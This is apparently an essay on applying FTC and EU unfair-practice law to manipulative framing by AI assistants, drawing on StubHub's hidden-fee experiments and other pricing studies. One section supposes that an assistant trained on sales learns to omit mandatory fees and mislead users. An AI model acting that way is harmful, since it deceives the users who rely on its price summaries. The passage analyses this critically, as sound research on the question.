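# Consumer-protection law as a test for manipulative framing by AI assistants

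## The legal tests for misleading presentation, and the AI systems they might govern

Consumer-protection law governs how businesses deal with people who buy for private purposes. Its central requirement is that businesses be honest. Dickinson (2025), in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, traces this requirement to fifteenth-century English disputes over undelivered wool and spoiled wine, and finds that much the same rule has applied ever since: sellers must not deceive, and buyers must look after their own interests.

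A ban on false statements protects buyers only partly, because a seller can mislead without making one. The seller can put one fact in the headline and another in the small print, leave a fact out, or supply it after the buyer has decided. An AI assistant, a conversational program that answers questions, compares products and sometimes makes purchases for its user, can mislead in the same ways. Its account of a hotel may contain only true statements and still leave the user with a wrong idea of the cost. Framing is the choice of what to say first, what to stress, what to leave out and how to word it, when the facts stay the same. The question is whether legal tests developed for sellers can identify the point at which an assistant's framing becomes manipulative.

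### One price, shown three ways

Hidden fees are the best-measured case of a true presentation that misleads. Suppose a concert ticket costs $100 plus a mandatory $25 fee. In partitioned pricing, the seller divides the price into a base price and one or more mandatory surcharges, and may show them all at the same time, as in "$100 + $25 fee". In drip pricing, the seller advertises the $100 and reveals the $25 only later in the purchase, typically at checkout. A third seller might list the ticket at $125. All three sellers give true figures and charge the same total.

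The buyers may still choose differently. If a rival site offers an equivalent seat for $115 with no added fee, anyone who sees "$100 + $25" and adds the two will notice that the rival is $10 cheaper. To a buyer who sees only $100, the rival looks $15 more expensive. By the time the fee appears, that buyer has picked a seat, typed in a name and perhaps closed the rival's tab.

The plain $125 listing can serve as a reference presentation, a neutral version used to measure the effect of a framing. StubHub, a ticket resale site, made that kind of comparison on its own users, who spent more when the fees were shown last. Prices are unusually convenient for this because almost everyone can agree on the neutral version, whereas few people would agree on a neutral description of a hotel.

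### The US tests: deception and unfairness

The main US rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, applies separate tests for unfairness and deception.

The deception test comes from a policy statement, in the form of a letter to Congress, in which the FTC (1983) distilled its earlier cases over the dissent of two commissioners. It has three elements:

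1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
2. It is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about a product.

The FTC (2016) repeated the same test when it turned to advertisements in deceptive formats.

On the first element, the FTC looks at the net impression of the whole presentation. In its Listerine case, for example, the mouthwash label carried the statement "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" immediately before a line about bad breath, colds and sore throats. The FTC found that placing the two statements side by side conveyed the claim that Listerine could cure or prevent colds.

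The FTC treats an omission as deceptive when consumers need the missing fact to correct a belief that the rest of the presentation created. It does not treat an omission as deceptive just because the missing fact would have helped. This limit matters for AI assistants because any answer leaves out most of what could be said.

A seller whose first contact with a buyer is deceptive may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. The FTC has applied this principle to door-to-door salespeople who misstated why they were calling. Accurate text may also fail to correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. But there is no fixed rule. In one case about a contest, the FTC accepted that the body of an advertisement corrected its headline, since nobody could enter without reading it. A ticket seller could make the same argument about a checkout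 page that every buyer must go through. The best reply is that the price shown without fees has already drawn the buyer's attention away from the rival by then.

A practice that misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers is deceptive, even if most consumers would not be misled. But a seller is not liable for a few people's unreasonable beliefs, such as that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. When a seller targets a group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond.

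Materiality is often easy to establish because the agency presumes that express claims are material. It generally presumes the same of information about a product's central characteristics, which can include its cost, safety and efficacy.

Much of what an AI assistant produces is advice, which is hard to fit into this scheme. The FTC generally does not act against correctly stated opinions if consumers understand their source and limits. It can act if the speaker does not honestly hold the opinion or misrepresents its basis. It also generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, because people ordinarily may rely on experts. The legal status of "this is the best hotel for you" therefore depends partly on whether users reasonably take the assistant for an expert, as many probably do. It is much less clear what it would mean for a language model to hold an opinion honestly.

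A practice can be legally unfair without misleading anyone. Congress put the unfairness test into statute in 1994, in section 45(n) of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC may consider public policy as evidence, but may not base a finding primarily on it.

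The FTC (1980) explained these terms in an earlier letter to two senators about its view of unfairness. Substantial injury usually means financial loss or a risk to health or safety. A small harm to many people can qualify, but emotional impact ordinarily does not. The agency expects people to avoid injury by shopping around, and it steps in when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice. In its starkest example, a company's servicemen took customers' furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy parts or services. In a less extreme example from the 1983 statement, the FTC required sellers of home insulation to disclose a standard performance figure, because buyers had no way to avoid a bad choice without a common measure.

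In the ticket example, charging each of a million buyers an extra $25 would be a substantial injury. It would be harder to show that buyers couldn't reasonably avoid the fee, since those who see it at checkout can still decline to buy. An enforcer would have to show that revealing the fee so late itself keeps buyers from avoiding it.

### The European directive

The core EU text is the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), which covers what traders do in connection with promoting, selling or supplying products to consumers, before, during and after a transaction. The latest amendment listed by the European Commission has applied since 27 September 2026, but the directive's basic structure is unchanged. Under its general clause, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence (the skill and care reasonably expected of an honest trader) and is likely to materially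 distort consumers' economic behaviour. The directive then singles out misleading and aggressive practices.

A practice is a misleading action if it contains false information, or if it deceives or is likely to deceive "in any way, including overall presentation", even if the information is factually correct. The deception must concern a listed subject, such as price, the product's main characteristics or "the motives for the commercial practice". The last of these could be important for an assistant that earns commission on what it recommends.

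A misleading omission leaves out material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. Hiding that information, giving it in an unclear, ambiguous or untimely way, or failing to identify commercial intent that isn't obvious from the context also counts as an omission. When a trader invites someone to buy at a stated price, the price including taxes and any additional delivery charges is automatically material. A fee that first appears at checkout may well count as untimely. Authorities must take into account the medium's limits of space and time, so a spoken answer from a voice assistant may lawfully include less information than a web page.

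Aggressive practices use harassment, coercion or undue influence, and significantly impair the consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Relevant factors include timing, persistence, and whether the trader knowingly exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

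All of these tests share two further concepts, the first of which is the transactional decision. This is a decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right over it, and it includes a decision to do nothing. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission issues updated guidance*, a law firm's summary, reports that the Commission includes any decision concerning a purchase. The EU's Court of Justice has held that even a decision to enter a shop can count.

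The second concept is the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Courts use their judgement to decide how this person would typically react, since the directive's recitals rule out a purely statistical test. The benchmark becomes the average member of a group if a practice targets that group, or if it foreseeably distorts the behaviour only of a group that is vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity.

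*Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) analyses a recent Italian case about how the average consumer responds to framing. The bank Compass Banca gave loan customers an optional insurance contract to sign at the same time as the loan. The insurance included cover for risks unrelated to the loan. Italy's competition authority found that this framing led customers to see the two products as one inseparable offer, classed it as an aggressive practice and fined the bank €4.7 million. The authority had wanted a seven-day gap between the two signatures. On appeal, an Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether the legal concept of the average consumer should now take account of what psychologists know about bounded rationality.

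In November 2024 the Court kept the old definition but accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. National courts can find a practice unfair because of such a bias only if it is "duly established" that the practice materially distorted behaviour in the particular situation. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a high threshold and expect national courts to differ in how they apply it. They suggest that a future Digital Fairness Act, meant to protect consumers online, may provide further guidance.

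The Court also repeated that disproportionate emphasis on some information can mislead even when the trader has disclosed everything. That principle comes from a 2016 case about the Danish television company Canal Digital, whose advertising stressed a monthly charge and played down a half-yearly card fee. This is partitioned pricing almost by definition, so EU law does not assume that showing every part of the price is enough to avoid misleading consumers.

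Finally, the directive blacklists certain practices, 31 in the original text, regardless of their effect on anyone's decision. The list includes false claims that an offer is about to expire, paid promotion in editorial content without clear disclosure, and creating the false impression that a trader is not acting as a trader. An assistant that presents paid placements as impartial advice comes close to the last two. The United Kingdom kept the directive's concepts after leaving the EU and has gone further on fees by banning drip pricing outright.

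These tests do not depend on the technology. The amended *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* expressly defines "ranking" as the relative prominence that a trader gives to products, "irrespective of the technological means used". An assistant that names one hotel first and another third is plausibly ranking them.

### Falsehood, intent, effect and loss

A company accused of misleading framing will usually reply that every statement was true, that nobody meant to mislead, that nobody was misled, or that nobody lost anything. The tests treat these replies as follows.

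| Test | Needs a falsehood? | Needs intent? | Needs proof of effect? | Needs proof of loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deception | No | No | No; a likelihood of misleading is enough | No; materiality stands in for injury |
| US unfairness | No | No | The practice must cause injury or be likely to | Yes, substantial injury, actual or likely |
| EU misleading action | No, if the presentation deceives | Not for an order to stop | A likely change in a transactional decision | No |
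| EU misleading omission | No | Not for an order to stop | A likely change in a transactional decision | No |
| EU aggressive practice | No; it needs harassment, coercion or undue influence | Not for an order to stop | Likely impairment of free choice and a likely change in a decision | No |
| EU automatically unfair practice | Depends on the item | Depends on the item | No | No |

Under the deception test, the FTC "need not prove actual injury to consumers" (Fair, 2019), a point settled enough to appear in practitioners' outlines. The FTC's 1983 statement goes further and calls injury and materiality "different names for the same concept", reasoning that people who would have chosen differently without the deception have already been harmed.

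Intent still matters in some cases. The FTC presumes that a reading of an advertisement is reasonable if the seller intended to convey it, and that an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary buyer would need the missing fact. Civil penalties for breaking an FTC rule require actual knowledge or knowledge fairly inferred from the circumstances. A few items on the EU blacklist mention purpose, such as advertising one product with the intention of promoting another. But an authority that only wants to stop a practice generally does not have to prove intent or knowledge, and this is what makes the law promising for AI, where there may be neither.

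### How users' choices train an assistant

An assistant is optimised on user choices when its developer trains or tunes it to produce outputs that users approve, click on, buy from or stay for. To do this, the developer repeats three steps many thousands of times.

1. The model generates several candidate replies to the same request. Generation involves some randomness, so the wording, order and emphasis vary.
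2. Each reply receives a number, the reward. It may come from people's ratings, or from behaviour such as a click, a purchase or another ten minutes of conversation.
3. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more probable and replies like the low-scoring ones less so.

People cannot rate every reply, so developers commonly train a second model, a reward model, to predict the ratings. Raters compare replies in pairs, and the reward model learns to give each reply a score r such that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for A predicts that about 73% of raters will prefer it. The score reflects accuracy only as far as raters notice and value it.

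Suppose a ticket seller trains its assistant with a reward of 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise. The reply "Great seats from $100" leads to a sale 12 times in 100, and "$125 including fees" 10 times in 100. If the assistant starts out using both equally often, the average reward is 0.11. The first reply earns 0.01 more than average and the second 0.01 less, so each round of training makes the first a little more common. After enough rounds, the assistant stops mentioning the fee in its opening message, although nobody at the company told it to hide the fee. A developer who anticipates this can prevent it by subtracting reward when the total price is missing, or by forbidding the omission outright.

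A website's A/B test works the same way. The company shows page A to a random half of its visitors and page B to the rest, counts purchases, and keeps the page that sells more. In both cases, people's behaviour determines which version is kept, and a version can win because it informs people better or because it misleads them.

The differences lie in who writes the versions and what evidence remains. A designer wrote both web pages, a manager can read them, and the records show how each affected sales. These records are close to ideal proof that a presentation changed decisions, which the Court of Justice wants "duly established", though a court would still have to ask whether the change was a distortion. In training, the model produces more variants than anyone could read, and what remains is a general tendency that appears in different words for different users. There may never have been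 a neutral version for comparison. An investigator could create one, for instance by putting the same requests to the model as it was before the sales-based training, but would have to defend that choice of baseline.

### Manipulation as philosophers define it

The legal tests depend on whether someone was likely to be misled, injured or pressured. Philosophers who write about manipulation mostly start from other criteria, and they disagree with one another.

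Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, holds that an attempt to influence people is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage their capacity for reflection and deliberation. On this definition, manipulation is a matter of degree and does not require a false belief. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in their 2019 work on online manipulation, emphasize concealment. They hold that manipulators exploit weak points in a person's decision-making without the person seeing how the influence works. The philosopher Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that the wrong lies in the manipulator's aim, which is to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator considers the right settings for that person. On his account, an adviser who is sincere but mistaken does not manipulate.

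One example shows how far these accounts diverge from legal deception and from each other. An assistant offers a ticket at $125, fees included, and adds, "You were sorry to miss the last tour." The user did say so months ago and has no false belief about the ticket, so the message is not deceptive under the FTC's test. Regret over a concert is also hardly the kind of grave misfortune that EU law covers. On Sunstein's account the case is arguable, because one's own past regret can be a good reason to buy. For Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, much depends on why the line appeared. If it appeared because such reminders had proved effective during training at selling tickets to people with this user's history, and the user has no idea of that, the influence is hidden in the way they object to. Noggle's account is hard to apply because it is unclear whether a trained assistant aims at anything.

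The EU's provisions on motives and commercial intent are closest to the concealment view, but they concern the trader's reasons for speaking and do not require anyone to explain why a particular sentence influences a particular person.

Some writers define manipulation more narrowly, in terms closer to deception. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, compares how medicine, politics and law use the word and finds a common core in which someone influences another's choice "through a form of deception or trickery". That definition is easier to enforce, and it would allow the concert message. Dickinson is cautious about any wider definition because a ban on manipulation as such, like the ban on manipulative interface design in the EU's Digital Services Act, covers truthful offers that are merely very persuasive and leaves regulators to decide which of them people would be better off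 declining. The objection has force, although the Act's ban does not apply where the 2005 directive already does. Dickinson (2026) later argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that general-purpose law is ready for AI as it stands.

This seems right for an assistant that hides a fee. But Krook worries about a chatbot that deepens a person's distress over weeks or months of conversations that each look insignificant. The FTC is willing to judge an entire "course of dealing", which could in principle include months of chat. But its deception test still concerns effects on conduct regarding a product, and emotional harm ordinarily doesn't count under its unfairness test.

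## The StubHub experiment on hidden ticket fees

Resellers on StubHub set a list price for each ticket, and the company adds a fee for the buyer. In 2015 the fee came to about 15% of the list price plus any delivery charge. In August of that year StubHub tested when to reveal the fee. Half of its US visitors saw it included in every price, and the other half saw it only at checkout. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analysed what the two groups bought.

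### Two versions of one site

StubHub added fees at checkout until January 2014, when it began showing the full price from the first page. The 2015 experiment compared this all-in display with a return to adding fees at checkout. It covered several million users over ten days.

When a visitor first opened an event page, StubHub randomly assigned their browser to one of the versions. The upfront group saw total prices throughout, with prominent notices that these included all charges. The checkout group saw only list prices while browsing, then saw the total when they reviewed their order before paying. Sellers could not charge the two groups different prices, so both chose from the same tickets at the same real cost. The upfront version is therefore the reference presentation, and the checkout version is drip pricing.

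The random assignment had two faults. It put everyone who logged in during the first half hour into the checkout group, along with too many users of one combination of browser and operating system. Blake and colleagues excluded these users, about a third of the traffic, from the main analysis and report that including them does not change the main results. The remaining groups were almost identical in number of earlier visits, time of day and use of Mac computers.

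### More buyers, and better seats

| Outcome over ten days | Checkout group compared with upfront group |
|---|---|
| Spending per visitor | +20.6% |
| Visitors who bought at least once | +14.1% |
| Spending per buyer | +5.4% |
| Average price per seat, among buyers | +5.7% |
| Seats per buyer | −2.3% |

StubHub's actual sales rates are a business secret, so each figure is a percentage of the upfront group's result. For every 1,000 buyers in the upfront group, a checkout group of the same size had about 1,141. At least 141 of those buyers, or roughly one in eight, would not have bought had they seen the full price from the start. The true number is higher if showing fees only at checkout also put some people off. One in eight may well be a significant minority for the FTC's deception test, but these are people whose decision changed, and some may not have held a false belief.

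Buyers in the checkout group also chose more expensive tickets, especially ones in the first four rows. To see how much this contributed, Blake and colleagues add the 14.1% rise in the number of buyers to the 5.4% rise in spending per buyer. The rise in spending per buyer makes up 28% of the 19.5% total.

That share is a minimum. The extra buyers the layout drew in probably bought cheap tickets, which lowers the group's average and hides some of the trading up by everyone else. In the extreme case where the extra buyers paid nothing, the others would have had to spend 20.3% more to produce the observed revenue. The effect on people who would have bought anyway is between 5.4% and 20.3%.

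An earlier trial had similar results. In 2012, when StubHub still normally added fees at checkout, the company randomly chose 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches and showed their prices with fees included. Visitors were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for those matches, and those who did buy chose seats about 12% lower in the price ranking. This trial was much smaller, and the drop in purchases narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.076). But because the price display depended on the match, a person who switched from phone to laptop could not land in the other group, which was a weakness of the 2015 design.

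### Why hidden fees sell dearer tickets

The paper explains both effects with a model of salience, which here means how noticeable the full price is when the buyer chooses. A ticket has a quality q and a full price p. A buyer who would pay θ dollars for each unit of quality gets a net benefit of θq − p. The buyer picks the ticket with the largest net benefit, or no ticket if every net benefit is negative.

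When the fee is hidden, the buyer makes the same comparison using a perceived price lower than p. The true price appears at checkout. Under the model's assumptions, the buyer still buys the ticket, either because giving up a chosen seat feels like a loss or because searching again is a nuisance.

Suppose a rear seat has a quality of 10 and a list price of $60, and a front seat has a quality of 14 and a list price of $100. A 15% fee brings the full prices to $69 and $115. A keen fan has a θ of 11, and a casual fan has a θ of 6.5.

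| Buyer and seat | Value to the buyer | Net benefit at full price | Apparent net benefit without the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen fan, rear seat | $110 | $41 | $50 |
| Keen fan, front seat | $154 | $39 | $54 |
| Casual fan, rear seat | $65 | −$4 | $5 |
| Casual fan, front seat | $91 | −$24 | −$9 |

When full prices are shown, the keen fan buys the rear seat and the casual fan stays home. Hiding the fee leads the keen fan to buy the front seat instead and the casual fan to buy the rear one. The casual fan's purchase is a mistake because the seat is worth $65 to them, which is more than the listed $60 but less than the full $69. The keen fan switches because the fee is a percentage. It adds $9 to the rear seat and $15 to the front seat, so the upgrade appears to cost $40 but really costs $46, and this fan values it at $44. A hidden flat fee would add the same amount to both seats and give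 the keen fan no reason to switch.

The experiment would have contradicted this model if buyers had expected the fee and allowed for it, leaving sales unchanged, or if late charges had annoyed them enough to reduce sales. The effect also grew with ticket price, as expected if more money is hidden when a percentage fee is left off more expensive tickets. In a draft of the same paper, Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2017) report that the checkout group was 1.02 times as likely as the upfront group to buy a ticket under $20, and 1.27 times as likely to buy one above $200.

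### Surprise or inconvenience

In StubHub's click records, 28.0% of visitors in the checkout group went from the event page to a particular ticket, compared with 23.6% in the upfront group. Of those who reached the final page, only 18.5% of the checkout group completed the purchase, compared with 33.4% of the upfront group. Many people in the checkout group turned back when the fee appeared, but so many more had reached the final page that sales were still higher than in the upfront group.

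The seats that the checkout group first selected were also almost 19% more expensive than the upfront group's, but the gap had shrunk to less than 7% by the time of purchase.

These figures are evidence against the argument that a compulsory checkout page corrects any earlier impression. Every buyer in the experiment had the chance to see the fee before paying it and could leave with a click. The page corrected much of the error, but the remaining error accounted for a fifth of StubHub's revenue from these visitors.

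Blake and colleagues read the exits at checkout as a sign that buyers were misinformed, but some buyers may have been comparing prices. A regular user who expects a fee still has to go to checkout to learn the exact total, and may do so for several seats before deciding. The checkout group was twice as likely to look at three or more listings. Blake and colleagues accept that hidden fees make searching harder as well as misleading people, and note that fewer than a quarter of the checkout group went back to look for other seats.

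The deception test suits buyers who were surprised by the fee, while the unfairness test better fits those who expected it but could not easily compare totals. The click records cannot show how many buyers were in each group.

Experience with the site seems to have protected users only a little. About two-thirds of browsers had no recorded earlier visit, and among these, showing fees only at checkout raised spending by 21.5%. The increase was 21.8% for browsers with one to nine earlier visits and 15.1% for those with ten or more, which made up 6% of the sample. The 15.1% estimate is imprecise, so its difference from the others could be due to chance. The increase in the likelihood of buying shrank more clearly, from 15.3% among new users to 10.2% among the most experienced. But the measure of experience counts visits rather than purchases, and a regular customer who had recently cleared their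 cookies would count as new.

On 1 September 2015 StubHub moved the whole site to checkout fees, which gave a second piece of evidence on whether buyers learn about the fee. If one purchase were enough to teach them, buyers from the old checkout group should have been more careful than buyers from the upfront group, who were now seeing checkout fees for the first time. Over the next three months the two groups spent the same amount per purchase. Buyers from the checkout group were also no less likely to return to StubHub. Perhaps few of them felt cheated, or perhaps they saw little point in leaving for rivals that priced the same way.

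### How much buyers lost

In *Massive experiment shows why ticket sellers hit you with last-second fees* (Foy, 2021), Steven Tadelis, one of the economists, says the harm to consumers is "clear from our study". The study is much better evidence of changed behaviour than of the size of the harm, because people who spent more also got better seats. In the worked example, the keen fan pays $46 more for a seat worth $44 more to them and loses $2. The casual fan pays $69 for a seat worth $65 to them and loses $4. Losses like these can still add up to a substantial injury, but they are far smaller than the extra revenue.

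The paper gives no estimate of buyers' losses. In an early draft about the 2012 trial, Blake, Coey and colleagues (2015) describe a way to calculate them but report no result. The method infers how much people value different seats from what they choose when they see full prices, then uses those values to score the choices people make when the fee is hidden. This works only if people choose correctly when they see full prices, and if fees affect them only through what they buy. The second assumption leaves out irritation and time wasted at checkout.

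It is also hard to predict what would happen if every site showed full prices. In 2015 StubHub's main rivals, Ticketmaster and SeatGeek, both added fees at checkout, so StubHub's all-in prices looked high next to theirs. Some of the people who left StubHub may have bought a similar ticket elsewhere and paid a fee there. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2018) point out in an earlier version of the paper that StubHub's layout would then have mattered much less to buyers' welfare. They found little sign of such switching in Google searches for the two rivals, but searches are a poor substitute for sales figures.

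StubHub itself seems to have thought competition mattered. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that the company gave up all-in prices in 2015 because they put it at a disadvantage against sites that hid their fees. It also quotes an internal forecast from June 2025 that StubHub would lose sales or market share under mandatory all-in pricing because "Lowest lead-in price wins". Part of the 21% might therefore disappear under a rule that bound every seller. Hiding fees would still do harm, because a site that hides them can take customers from one that doesn't.

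Ticket sellers also adapted to the new layout. After the whole site switched, the share of listings with a round list price rose by about five percentage points, plausibly because buyers now saw that price. Sellers also offered relatively more seats near the front. Blake and colleagues estimate that a listing became 3.7% more likely to be in row A than in row B, compared with 15% in the 2018 version of their paper. Both estimates compare the weeks before the switch with the weeks after it, when the American football season had begun, so they are much weaker evidence than the randomised results.

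### A test that records no reasons

StubHub earned 21% more revenue from the layout with hidden fees than from the one that showed the full price, and it adopted the hidden-fee layout everywhere as soon as the test ended. An economist or a court can use the same figure to measure how much hiding the fees changed people's spending.

A test like this can lead a company to choose a misleading layout even if no one intends to mislead. A designer might move the fees to the checkout page just to tidy up a crowded list. If that version brings in more revenue, the manager who approves it may never find out that it did so because people misjudged the price, since sales figures don't show why people bought.

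StubHub can hardly claim this kind of innocence, because it had used both layouts before and its own 2012 trial had suggested that all-in prices reduced sales. It still went on to adopt all-in prices, so a company can act against its own test results, at least until competition makes that too expensive.

The result also depends on what the company counts. If StubHub had ranked the layouts by the share of people who still wanted the ticket once they reached the final price, the all-in version would have won by 33.4% to 18.5%. The same records contained both measures, but an assistant trained with a reward for each completed sale would learn only from the sales.

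## Other experiments on divided and late-revealed prices

StubHub's experiment tested only fees revealed late in the purchase, on one site. Other researchers have studied surcharges shown next to the base price, why people still buy after seeing the full cost, and how sellers respond when a regulator requires them to show total prices. Their results are more mixed than StubHub's, where revenue rose 21%.

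### Surcharges in plain view

*Divide and Prosper* (Morwitz, Greenleaf and Johnson, 1998) reported the first experiments on partitioned pricing, which divides a price into a base price and a surcharge. In one, students bid for a jar of pennies, and some had to pay a 15% buyer's premium on top of their bid. Another compared telephones sold with and without a separate shipping charge. Dividing the price lowered the total that people later recalled and increased demand. Students also reacted less to a surcharge given as a percentage than to one given in dollars.

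Anchoring or inattention could explain this. A buyer who anchors on the base price adjusts upward too little, while an inattentive buyer doesn't notice the surcharge. If the price is shown as "$100 + $25 fee", the first might remember $115 and the second $100. Larger print should help the inattentive buyer, but the anchoring buyer needs to be shown the total.

*A Test of the Revenue Equivalence Theorem using Field Experiments on eBay* reports 80 auctions that Hossain and Morgan ran in 2001 and 2002. They sold four new copies each of ten music CDs and ten Xbox games. The winner pays the winning bid plus the seller's shipping charge, so someone who values a game at $40 should bid up to $40 if shipping is free and up to $36 if it costs $4. They ran the auctions in matched pairs. In one auction of each pair, they moved about $4 from the opening bid to the shipping charge, which kept the lowest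 possible total the same. Bidders could read the shipping charge before bidding, but eBay displayed the current bid much more prominently.

| Item and lowest possible total | Shipping charges compared | Pairs in which dearer shipping earned more | Average gain from dearer shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDs, $4 | $0 and $3.99 | 9 of 10 | $1.79 (21%) |
| Xbox games, $4 | $0 and $3.99 | 7 of 10 | $0.71 (2%) |
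| CDs, $8 | $2 and $6 | 4 of 8 | No clear difference |
| Xbox games, $8 | $2 and $6 | 10 of 10 | $4.11 (11%) |

The effect disappeared for CDs with $6 shipping. The published version, *Plus Shipping and Handling* (2006), limits the finding to cases where the shipping charge "is not excessive". eBay sellers usually charged $3 to $4 to ship a new CD and $5 to $6 for a game, so bidders may overlook an ordinary shipping charge but notice an unusually high one, which would leave them less protected against modest fees.

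Part of the gain may be specific to auctions. Low opening bids attracted more bidders and attracted them earlier. A bidder who sorts listings by price will see the one-cent auction first, even if they intend to count the shipping. The extra bidding that follows has no equivalent in a shop with fixed prices.

### When a separate charge puts buyers off

*The price does not include additional taxes, fees, and surcharges* (Greenleaf, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) reviews this research at length. On average, people pay too little attention to surcharges, underestimate totals and become more likely to buy, but the effects vary a lot. *A Multi-Method Examination of Partitioned Pricing* (Abraham, 2015) pools 149 results from 43 studies with 12,878 participants. It examines several conditions, including how much benefit buyers see in whatever the surcharge pays for and how common divided prices are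 in that market.

Dividing a price can even reduce demand. *Partitioned pricing* (2007) reports three studies on how reasonable a surcharge seems and on people's "need for cognition", meaning their inclination to think things through. People with a high need for cognition look more closely at surcharges. If they find a surcharge unreasonable, they are sometimes less willing to buy at a divided price than at a combined one.

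The same layout can therefore mislead one buyer and put off another. This is a reason to prefer the Court of Justice's approach in Canal Digital, which was concerned with disproportionate emphasis, to a rule against itemising prices at all.

### Charges that appear at the till

American shops usually leave sales tax off shelf labels and add it at the till, which is an everyday form of drip pricing. In 2009 the economists Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft reported an experiment in a Californian supermarket where the tax was 7.375%. For three weeks they added labels with the tax-inclusive price to about 750 products, such as cosmetics and deodorants. Sales of those products fell by about 8% compared with other products and similar shops. The economists infer that shoppers normally responded to the tax as if it were about a third of its real size.

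Most of the customers surveyed knew which goods were taxable, but shoppers failed to use this knowledge when choosing what to buy. A general notice that "additional charges apply" would have given them no new information, whereas displaying the total price on the shelf changed what they bought.

### Why people stay after the total appears

In *Consumer Reactions to Drip Pricing*, Santana, Dallas and Morwitz ran six experiments to find out why so many shoppers complete a purchase after late fees are revealed, even though they can still walk away. The fees were for optional extras, so the results apply to mandatory fees only by analogy.

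In the first experiment, 408 online workers booked an imaginary flight and earned a small bonus for every dollar they saved. One airline charged $239 with bags and a reserved seat included. The other charged $194 plus extras, and a carry-on bag both ways brought that to $250. Half the participants saw the prices of the extras before choosing an airline, and the other half saw them only afterwards. Both groups saw an asterisk warning that the $194 fare might carry extra charges. Everyone saw the final total and could start again.

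When the extras came late, 54.5% of participants first chose the $194 fare, compared with 11.7% when the extras came upfront. About a quarter of the group that saw the extras late started again. By the end, 36.5% of the late group still had the $194 fare, compared with 10.2% of the upfront group.

Many of them would have paid less with the other airline. The table shows the share of people in three of the experiments who ended up with the more expensive option, counting the extras they had chosen.

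| Experiment | Participants | Overpaid, extras shown upfront | Overpaid, extras shown late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, with a bonus for saving | 408 | 7.8% | 24.5% |
| Flight, with no bonus | 397 | 8.7% | 17.9% |
| Hotel, with one participant winning their choice | 93 | 6.5% | 27.7% |

The effect on the average price paid was weaker. The average rose by a statistically significant amount only in the first experiment, by $7. Some people who chose the low fare took no bags and saved money. Fees revealed late in these experiments hurt a minority of people, which fits the FTC's "significant minority" standard better than a claim of large average losses.

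Late disclosure led more people to choose the wrong option at first, and ordinary reluctance to redo a task kept many of them there. Few people in either group started again, but those shown the fees late did so more often, so the delay did not itself cause the reluctance.

Part of that reluctance came from overestimating the effort. Participants who kept the low fare thought starting again would take over five and a half minutes and save about $15, but those who started again needed about 75 seconds and saved about $26. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of starting again, since the people with the most to gain were probably the most likely to do it.

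A further experiment, with 805 participants, is more convincing because the researchers directly changed how easy it was to compare prices. Some participants saw a line of text repeating the other airline's price next to their own final total. Among those shown the fees late, this reminder cut the share who overpaid from 15.2% to 6.9%, close to the 6.2% among people who saw the fees upfront and also got the reminder. The reminder may have saved them a search or corrected a bad memory of the rival's price.

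People also defend their own decisions. In an experiment with 402 participants, some made a purchase whose fees were revealed late, and others watched a person called Alex make the same purchase. On a seven-point scale, the buyers rated their satisfaction at 3.48, while the onlookers rated Alex's purchase at 2.55. When the fees were shown upfront, the two groups gave similar ratings.

Santana and colleagues also blame mistaken beliefs about rivals' fees. Participants who kept the low fare tended to agree that all airlines charge similar extra fees, although the page had told them that only one of the two airlines charged them. The experimental evidence for this cause is weaker. In a test with 400 people choosing hotels, those who read an article stating that fees differ between companies were not significantly more likely to start again than those who read that fees are similar. Among people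 who saw fees revealed late, 13.0% of those told that fees differ overpaid, compared with 9.6% of those told that fees are similar.

Hossain, the economist who ran the eBay auctions, concludes in *Price Transparency* (2026) that researchers have still not thoroughly analysed why divided and late-revealed prices affect buyers. A regulator may not need that analysis, because showing the total before buyers choose is the right response to both inattention and reluctance to search again.

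Software that shops on someone's behalf does not necessarily share these weaknesses. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how well online shops serve AI shopping agents, points out that an agent with a fixed budget can be told to stop whenever it cannot put an upper limit on the total. Such an agent treats a missing tax figure as missing evidence, and the omission does not make it more likely to buy. But a person who reads the agent's summary and then decides is in the same position as the supermarket shoppers, and needs the summary to put the total first.

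### Why competition may leave hidden charges alone

Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson argued in 2006 that an honest firm often can't profit by exposing a competitor's hidden charge.

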